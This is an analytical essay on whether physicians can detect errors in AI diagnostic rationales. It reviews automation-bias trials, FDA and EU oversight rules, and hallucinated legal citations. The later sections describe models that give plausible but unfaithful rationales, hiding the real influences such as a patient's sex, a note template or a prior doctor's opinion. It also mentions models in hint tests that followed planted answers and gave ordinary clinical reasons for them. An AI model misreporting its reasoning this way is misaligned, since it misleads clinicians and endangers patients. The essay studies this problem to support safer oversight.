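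Even with the chart, a physician may be unable to check a rationale because nobody ordered a test she needs, such as the genetic tests in Braitsch and colleagues' blood-cancer cases. A model may also accurately describe three small trials that favour a treatment but leave out a large one that found no benefit. She won't find the large trial by opening every citation, so she has to know about it already or search for it.

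### How many errors do trainees catch?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, tested trainee general practitioners on ChatGPT-4o's own mistakes, with no planted ones. They identified 87 hallucinations, a term they used for three kinds of response:

- a correct answer with a flawed explanation
- a wrong answer with an explanation that contradicts the facts
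- a wrong answer with a correct explanation.

The 137 trainees detected these with a mean accuracy of 55.0%. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because someone who calls everything a hallucination will catch all 87. The researchers therefore also calculated *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed responses that a reader flags, F is the share of sound responses she flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell flawed responses from sound ones flags both at the same rate and scores 0. The trainees averaged 0.39. If the 55% is the share of flawed responses they flagged, this score means they also flagged about 40% of the sound ones.

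The rates of 65% and 18% for Savage and colleagues' two physicians give a d′ of about 1.3. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined errors differently, but the gap is large.

Today's trainees may also do better than these did. Their average age was 26, half were unfamiliar with AI, and 35% had never used it. Experienced physicians may do better too. But ChatGPT-4o was least accurate on questions about professional practice, where it was right 57.0% of the time, and accuracy fell to 44.2% after human verification. The hallucinations mostly occurred on questions that required people to apply knowledge or evaluate something, so looking up isolated facts would often have missed them.

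When an AI system gives a correct explanation but a wrong answer, the expert needs Ashoo's third and most demanding check, because the only mistake is in the step from the explanation to the answer.

### Proofs and court filings

Mathematicians have found a way to do this last check with almost no effort. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A reader then has to trust the checking program instead of the author, and that program is usually built around a small core that many people have examined. She also has to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what she thinks it means.

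A proof checker is very useful when the author is an AI system. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal expertise in the subject. Once a proof has passed the checker, neither the person's credentials nor the agent's usual error rate matters.

No program can check the rationale for fat embolism in this way. Its premises are observations, such as spots on a woman's chest, so somebody has to examine her. There are also no fixed rules that lead from petechiae, confusion and breathlessness to a single diagnosis, because a clot could occasionally produce the same findings. The findings change how likely fat embolism is, and physicians can reasonably disagree about how much.

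Legal citations are closer to what a physician might have to check. The first check is whether the cited decision exists, and because courts publish their decisions, anyone with access to a legal database can look one up in a minute or two. Yet in 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

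The lawyers had the training, the time and specific claims to check, but they lacked a reason to doubt the text. A rationale can therefore go unchecked even when it is easy to check. The airline's lawyers exposed the invented cases when they looked for them and couldn't find them. In court, an opponent gains by finding mistakes, but on a ward the physician who reads the rationale may be the only person who checks it.

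### When the model knows more than the reader

Checking gets harder as models improve, because a reader who thinks the model has made a mistake may be the one who is wrong. Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less without AI. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the answers. At first, the researchers thought that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had answered several incorrectly. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

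Physicists found something similar in a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), when they re-examined answers that established physics tests had marked wrong. They reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on three tests built from publicly available questions. They attributed only four to the model and the rest to faulty questions, incorrect answer keys and graders that marked correct answers wrong. One automatic grader gave the model no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had it as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

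The audit of those three tests covered only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. It would have missed any mistake that the model and the answer key shared, so it can't show how often the tests gave credit for wrong answers. It does show that experts' disagreement with a strong model can be poor evidence that the model is wrong. Studies of rationales call for the same caution, because some of the flaws that physicians reported in rationales for right answers may have been the physicians' own mistakes.

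Suppose a model is right about 97% of cases of a certain kind and a physician is right about 78%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds that it is the model are

(0.97 × 0.22) : (0.78 × 0.03) ≈ 9 : 1

So she would usually be wrong to trust her own judgment over the model's. Fok and Weld similarly prefer to call reliance appropriate when someone follows whichever judgment, her own or the model's, is expected to do better given what she knows at the time. The usual definition, following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, depends on whether the advice is right, which nobody knows until afterwards.

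A doctor who disagrees with a model can better judge which of them is right if she knows what they disagree about. If the rationale mentions petechiae and she is looking at bruises, she should be quick to overrule the model, because its information about the spots came from somebody's notes and its superior knowledge of medicine is irrelevant. If they disagree about whether fat embolism can cause a fever, the model is more likely to be right, and she should look it up before rejecting the answer.

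The physicists could settle their disagreements by redoing the calculation. A physician can sometimes settle a question by ordering a scan, but for many patients no test will do so in time.

### What the law expects of the reader

In the United States, whether a professional can check a recommendation helps determine whether the software that produced it counts as a medical device. Congress changed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, is the agency that regulates medical devices. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition:

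1. It isn't intended to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from systems such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

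The fourth criterion is a legal version of the argument for reading rationales. Software doesn't need FDA oversight as a device if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations herself.

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the agency reads the law. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing on the document, officials recommended that developers describe their sources in plain language and put the information most important to the decision first. They also said that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user doesn't have time to consider other information. Software that predicts whether a patient will have a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore fails the fourth criterion. A program that diagnosed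 the woman with the broken hip would very likely fail it too, because her doctors have to act at once. If the program read her CT scan, it would also fail the first criterion.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the FDA's position on automation bias controversial. Physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and the FDA's only citation for its concern is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, which is weak support for a rule about medicine. Better evidence now exists, including a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In that trial, physicians with training in AI did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

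In its new guidance, the FDA asks for less disclosure than it did in the 2022 version. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency still recommends a plain-language description of the software's inputs and algorithm, but now accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user. They see this as good news for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

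That leaves open what "basis" means for a language model. It could mean the evidence in favour of a recommendation, which a physician can review by reading the rationale as an argument, or it could mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation. These are the same for a program that applies a published risk formula, but they may be quite different for a language model. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do, and the statute doesn't set a share of errors that physicians must be able to catch, so a result like the trainees' 55% wouldn't by itself determine whether a product meets the criterion.

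The European Union's AI Act has no similar exemption. Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act, as adopted in 2024, would apply these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

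The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer than the American test to requiring that the reader know enough. But a physician could understand a system's general limitations well, and have full authority to overrule it, without being able to tell whether its rationale for diagnosing fat embolism omits the missed doses on the drug chart.

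## What happens to physicians' decisions when they see a rationale?

A rationale doesn't protect a patient if the physician could have found a mistake in it but accepts the diagnosis anyway. Several randomised trials now give some evidence of what physicians do.

### Two scores for each rationale

To find out what a rationale adds, experiments need to give people the same advice with and without it and score the results separately for right and wrong advice, as Zhu and colleagues did. Many experiments instead compare people who have an AI system's advice and rationale with people who have no AI, so any improvement may come from the advice alone. A single overall score can also hide the harm that a rationale does when the advice is wrong.

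If *p* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, then

change in accuracy = *p* × (change when the advice is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change when it is wrong)

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both changes in 623 people with no medical background. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. The participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without help from an image classifier, which labeled ten correctly and two incorrectly.

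Some people saw only the classifier's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation. The image-reading version of GPT-4 wrote the explanations to fit whatever the classifier had predicted. They were therefore arguments for another system's answer, and nobody could have read them as that system's own account of itself. This is how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy:

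| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations have the best result in the last column because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice. If people had followed a less accurate classifier just as readily, written explanations would have done worse than the bare prediction at any accuracy below about 58%.

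The explanations made lay people follow the classifier more, but didn't make them better at telling when they should follow it. The question is whether physicians do better.

### Radiologists with four kinds of help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of written rationales on specialists. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis without seeing any options.

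The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- 24 had no AI.
- 24 saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4 produced all the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

| Kind of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
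|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group also beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors".

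The groups didn't receive the same advice, which weakens this result as support for rationales. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a bare answer. That one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points of accuracy gained over the bare answer.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The step-by-step group still did better, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times those of the bare-answer group. Second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 78% with no AI, 90% with a bare answer, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list, and the step-by-step reasoning had no significant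 effect. Given the group sizes, these percentages fit a set of only eight cases. Because the radiologists did so well, GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all of these cases, so this analysis provides very little evidence about wrong advice.

The result also depends on how the researchers adjust for differences between the radiologists. When they adjust for experience, expertise, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI, the reported gain over the bare answer is 7.0 points, which is no longer significant at the 5% level (*P* = 0.081). This figure may be a mistake, because the paper gives the same estimate, interval and *P*-value for a comparison with the group that had no AI. If 7.0 points is the bare-answer group's lead over the no-AI group, the adjusted gain from step-by-step reasoning is 8.1 points, and the paper doesn't report whether that gain is significant.

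Adjusting further for the time radiologists took, the length of the advice, and the length of their answers shrinks the gain over the bare answer to 2.5 points. This adjustment is probably too strict. Step-by-step advice averaged 189 words and bare answers 63, so adjusting for length removes part of what the researchers were trying to measure.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues also report how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, this means the first item.

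| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Bare answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | (no cases) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists in the step-by-step group followed 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation and 90.8% of those that came with a correct one. If they had been judging the diagnosis by the reasoning, they should have been warier when the explanation was wrong. Their behavior suggests that they were mostly judging the diagnosis by the scan. That may be sensible, because a radiologist who can see the disease on the scan has no reason to reject the diagnosis over a slip in the text.

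The last row is more important. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had read its reasoning agreed with it 30.4% of the time. Those who had seen only its answer agreed about 28% of the time, if we pool the two kinds of wrong answer. Reading the reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

It's possible to work out roughly where the 7.2 points came from. Pooling the first two rows, the step-by-step group followed about 92.4% of right diagnoses and the bare-answer group about 88.9%. Cases with right advice therefore contributed

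- 0.80 × 92.4 ≈ 73.9 points to the step-by-step group's accuracy
- 0.75 × 88.9 ≈ 66.7 points to the bare-answer group's accuracy.

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire gain. About 4.6 points come from the extra case GPT-4 got right, and the other 2.6 from radiologists following correct advice more often. Cases with wrong advice contributed about the same to both groups. The step-by-step group had four such cases and the bare-answer group had five, so the step-by-step group may have done slightly better on each, but there is little sign that reading the reasoning helped radiologists correct GPT-4's mistakes.

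Following right advice more often is still valuable. The paper reports that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Someone who copied all of its step-by-step diagnoses would have scored 80%, higher than the average for the radiologists who read them. Those radiologists each rejected an average of about 1.2 right diagnoses and 2.8 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis raises a radiologist's score only if she then finds the right one. Since the group averaged below 80%, its members must have done that fewer than 1.2 times each, on average.

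*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier trial with a similar result. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have asked GPT-4 for as many reasons as they liked. Their bigger problem seems to have been using a good model too little.

Radiologists did badly with the list of five possible diagnoses. In the seven cases where its first suggestion was wrong, they followed that suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of those cases. This casts some doubt on the idea that physicians need to see the alternatives compared. Spitzer and colleagues think that naming five possibilities makes a list feel complete, so people stop looking for others. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams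 of the ways something can go wrong, in which people often fail to notice missing branches.

That may be right, but the list's first item was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step answer in only four, so the list may have contained more tempting mistakes. With so few wrong answers in each format, one that was very convincing could change the percentages a lot. The justifications were also short, and a list that set out how well each finding fitted each disease might have worked better.

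### A model that uses a bad rule

GPT-4's errors in that trial were individual mistakes. A physician might be more likely to notice when a model repeats a mistake for the same bad reason, such as the crude rule that sudden breathlessness after a bone operation means fat embolism.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. Each was assigned six cases with a model's predictions. In three of these, the researchers had deliberately given the model a bad rule, such as rating pneumonia as likely whenever the patient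 was 80 or older.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. This is the right comparison, because both halves received the same predictions. Without any AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate, and the predictions changed that as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

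The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (95% interval, −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that some of the maps highlighted signs unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to work out for herself that the model is estimating the patient's age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

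A written rationale could make it much easier for physicians to spot a model's reliance on age. Almost any physician would object to "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 84", but a language model with that bias might not write that sentence. In the hint tests, models often followed a planted answer and then gave ordinary clinical reasons for it, and a model that relied on age might do the same. Jabbour and colleagues tested older image classifiers with heat maps, so their trial can't settle whether text would have helped.

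### Do physicians resist bad explanations?

The dermatology study's results seem more encouraging. Besides the lay people, Xu and colleagues recruited 153 primary care physicians and gave them the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. They had help from a classifier that was right about 79% of the time.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing a prediction alone raised that by 25.8 points, and seeing a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). When the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Orson Xu, the lead author, says a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind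 and checks the AI against her training, "so a bad explanation gets caught" (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. If a physician abandons her own wrong diagnosis for the classifier's wrong one, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. We would need to know how often the physicians switched to the classifier's wrong answers to tell whether they caught bad explanations.

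The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the classifier was wrong. Medical students doing the same task were more often deferential than physicians, which the researchers take as a sign that expertise protects people. But each physician saw only two or three photographs that the classifier got wrong. A physician who ignored the classifier and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of these right would still have a 69% to 78% chance of being classed as deferential. The measure therefore doesn't separate following bad advice from not knowing dermatology, and students probably know less dermatology.

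There is better evidence that written explanations help physicians judge when their diagnoses are right. With no AI, physicians' confidence barely correlated with whether they were right (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. The benefit held even when the classifier was wrong, while the other kinds of help made physicians' confidence a worse guide. This could matter more to a general practitioner than a few points of accuracy, because she often has to decide whether to treat a rash herself or refer the patient to a dermatologist, and it helps to know which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong.

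Timing also mattered. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Among physicians, seeing a written explanation first increased the share who counted as deferential by 19 points, more than any other kind of help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this the "weak point" in the firewall that expertise provides. By the end of the experiment, when everyone had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues mention an older trial in which diagnostic suggestions helped general practitioners only when given early. These results are compatible, because advice will have more influence, whether right or wrong, if it arrives before someone has made up their mind.

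### Students and specialists

People with very little clinical knowledge seem to be the easiest to mislead. The medical students in the trial by Teng and colleagues had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 exam-style questions. A third of them had no AI explanations, a third saw correct ones, and a third saw misleading ones that often combined true premises with a false conclusion. The main results come from Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial:

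| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that chose the planted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation made the students more confident. Students given misleading explanations chose the planted option on about 64% of questions, compared with about 20% among students given none. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students chose the planted option.

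The small effect of the correct explanations is harder to explain. If the questions had the usual four or five options, students who saw no explanations scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Correct explanations raised scores by only two points, although misleading ones shifted nearly half of the answers. If students believed whatever they read, the correct explanations should have been very effective. Perhaps the correct explanations described the relevant medicine without pointing as clearly to one option. The trial also had no group that saw an answer without reasons, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of being told what to choose.

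Practising clinicians with less experience may gain more. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave doctors a recommended insulin dose along with the factors that had most influenced it. Junior clinicians chose significantly more accurate doses with this help, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

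For specialists, the reasons usually add a little on top of the answer:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with bare AI predictions and 82.7% accurate with explanations as well. The improvement was significant, but 20 of them got worse.
- The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps took it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

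Explanations can also change what physicians think of a system without changing their decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases using decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format affected how long they took and how much they trusted the system, but had no significant effect on their accuracy, which was already above 95% and had little room to improve.

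### When researchers plant the errors

The best-known result on overreliance comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. It tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, describes these as subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

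Physicians who received the flawed recommendations chose the right top diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 90% for the other physicians. Both figures include the three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered accuracy on the other three from about 90% to about 62%.

This is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they have learned to expect it. But no group saw the same flawed diagnoses without rationales, so the trial can't show how the rationales affected physicians' decisions. The rationales may have made the errors more convincing or helped some physicians notice them. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have on their own.

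Another difficulty is that physicians who agree with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* addresses this problem. An AI system listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses, but the researchers hid its suggestions in some of them. When the system was wrong, physicians' diagnoses matched its suggestion 56.9% of the time if they could see it and 40.4% of the time if they couldn't.

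So the advice didn't cause most of the agreement. The remaining 16.5 points may reflect overreliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, some of the radiologists who agreed with 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses would probably have made the same mistakes alone.

### Why the trials disagree

The five main studies asked quite different questions:

| | Who decided | What reasons they saw | Where the wrong advice came from | Did a group see the same advice without reasons? |
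|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step text, or a list | GPT-4's own mistakes, in 20% to 35% of cases | Nearly |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Heat maps | Bad rules built into the model, in half of the cases with AI | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians and lay people | Text, heat maps or similar images | The classifier's own mistakes, in 17% to 21% of cases | Yes |
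| Teng and colleagues | Students | Text | Written to mislead, on every question in one group | No |
| The *NEJM AI* trial | Physicians trained in AI | ChatGPT's recommendations | Planted, in half of the cases in one group | No |

Expertise explains some of the disagreement. Lay people and students had little knowledge to check explanations against, and they followed wrong ones. But the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial were qualified, and their accuracy still fell 11 points with a biased model, while the accuracy of physicians in the dermatology study barely fell. The clearest difference between the two groups is that the clinicians in Jabbour's trial were right 73% of the time on their own, and the dermatology physicians 11.5%. The latter therefore had much less accuracy to lose by following wrong advice.

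For the same reason, it matters whether the researchers planted the errors. A model's own mistakes often fall on cases that are difficult for everyone, so physicians who reject the advice may still get the diagnosis wrong. Planted errors can fall on cases that most physicians would have got right, as they presumably did in the *NEJM AI* trial, since the physicians given sound recommendations did very well. This makes overreliance easier to see, but it may exaggerate the harm a model's own mistakes would do. Models do sometimes fail where people do well, however. In the dermatology study, the classifier struggled with images that had unexpected features, and people often did better on those.

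The kind of explanation also matters. The radiologists did better with step-by-step text than with a list, and heat maps did little to expose biased models. But lay people followed the classifier more when they saw written explanations than when they saw heat maps, whether it was right or wrong. A heat map that nobody can interpret won't warn or persuade anyone, while text can do both. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the reader already knows.

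The share of wrong advice affects the results directly, because it is part of the formula for the change in accuracy, and perhaps also by changing how physicians behave. They may stop trusting the other recommendations if they notice that half are wrong, and may stop reading the rationales if only one in 50 is wrong. None of the five studies tested written rationales from a model that was wrong that rarely.

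Together, the five trials give fairly good evidence that advice changes physicians' decisions, and some evidence that reasons make specialists more willing to follow correct advice. None shows that adding a written rationale to an answer makes physicians reject more wrong advice, which is the effect that matters most to the argument for reading rationales. The trials were too small and too varied to rule out this effect, especially for physicians who make their own diagnosis first and have time to check.

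### What written cases leave out

In most of these studies, the physician reads a case that someone else has put together, which includes the relevant findings and usually few irrelevant ones. On a ward, a physician treating the woman with the broken hip would have to decide what to look for, and the missed doses of blood thinner might be on a chart that nobody had opened. Written cases can't show whether a rationale would lead the physician to check the chart or to believe she already knew enough.

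Participants in these studies also know that they are being tested and that no patient will die if they are wrong, which could make them more or less careful than usual. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit for the cases, whereas a physician on a busy night might spend ten seconds on a rationale. Their study also measured only whether the diagnosis was right, although some mistakes do far more harm than others.

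A single session also can't show how physicians' habits change. A physician might read every rationale closely in her first week with a system and hardly glance at them after six months of good advice. She might also lose some of the skill she needs to check them. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unassisted examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have caused the fall, and the AI gave no written reasons. But if the same thing happened with diagnosis, physicians could become worse at judging rationales the more they used them.

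Experience with AI might also help, at least under supervision. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast the trial of misleading explanations with a study that followed 372 senior medical students through a year of clinical rotations. The students used AI alongside experienced clinicians, and those who engaged with it more later reported better AI literacy, which was linked to higher critical thinking scores. The students rated themselves, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial of their diagnoses would be.

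Research on real patients is still uncommon. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with medical AI. Most measured short-term task performance, and of the 26 studies about treatment decisions, only four measured patients' clinical outcomes in real care. Of the 140 studies, 53 included explanations or information about uncertainty. Many of these reported that explanations improved accuracy or understanding, but 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding to mental workload or making people rely too much on the AI.

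Large trials in clinics are possible. Sánchez describes one in Sweden that included more than 100,000 women having breast screening. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial tested the whole system and didn't compare the same advice with and without written reasons.

A hospital that already used a diagnostic model could make that comparison by hiding the rationale from physicians for a random half of its patients, but it would need many patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of patients, and physicians follow 70% of its wrong answers without a rationale and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 356 wrong answers in each half, or roughly 14,000 patients in total. It would also have to find out later which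 answers had been wrong. Researchers who plant errors in half of their cases can look for the same effect with far fewer cases, which is a good reason to plant them, even though the results are harder to apply to a hospital ward.

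## How can a plausible but unfaithful explanation mislead its readers?

The trials mostly measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis. An unfaithful rationale can mislead a physician even when the diagnosis is right, because it gives her a false belief about how the model reached its answer. How the rationale came to be false determines what she wrongly concludes and what would show her the mistake.

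### When the real reason is missing

Suppose a model has learned from old records to attribute chest pain to anxiety more readily in women. It diagnoses a 45-year-old woman's chest pain as a panic attack, citing her normal heart tracing, fast breathing and recent bereavement. All three details are true, and a careful physician might cite them too. A physician who reads this explanation concludes that the model would give the same diagnosis to anyone with these findings, but it would recommend more heart tests for a man.

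An unfaithful rationale can hide a shortcut in the same way. A model might rate patients as seriously ill because their notes use the intensive care unit's template, while its rationale cites their low blood pressure. A physician who believed the rationale would expect the model to work equally well in a hospital that uses one template for everyone.

Medical knowledge doesn't do much to protect a reader from a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared how doctors and students used explanations to decide whether to trust a model. The students, who were the laypeople in the medical part of the study, tended to rely on a score for how faithful each explanation was. The doctors relied on whether the explanation matched what they already knew. Physicians on a ward don't get a faithfulness score, and a language model that has learned from medical textbooks can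 easily give them an explanation that matches their knowledge but cites findings that had no influence on its answer.

The physician couldn't tell from the woman's chart that her sex had influenced the answer. The hospital would have to run counterfactual cases, with the same notes but a male patient. If the model answered "panic attack" in 70 of 100 runs for the woman and 40 of 100 for the man, sex would clearly be affecting the answer. That wouldn't prove the model was biased, since some diseases are more common in one sex. But a rationale that mentioned her sex would let the physician judge whether the model had given it too much weight. To find a shortcut, the hospital needs to test the model on patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as very sick people whose notes use the ordinary template.

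### An echo that looks like a second opinion

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to the emergency department with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. The first doctor to see him writes "probable heart attack" in the notes. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A nurse records that his blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right. He actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and the blood-thinning drugs that doctors give for a heart attack could kill him.

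A second physician gives the notes to a language model. The model adopts the first doctor's diagnosis of a heart attack and lists four reasons for it: the sudden chest pain, the man's age, his high blood pressure and the raised troponin. All four are true and fit the diagnosis. The rationale leaves out the first doctor's opinion, the pain in the man's back and the difference in blood pressure between his arms.

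The physician now thinks that a doctor and a model independently reached the same diagnosis. Suppose that heart attack and dissection are the only possibilities, and that the doctor and the model, each working alone, would be right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The doctor's opinion alone makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of a heart attack. If the model independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1.

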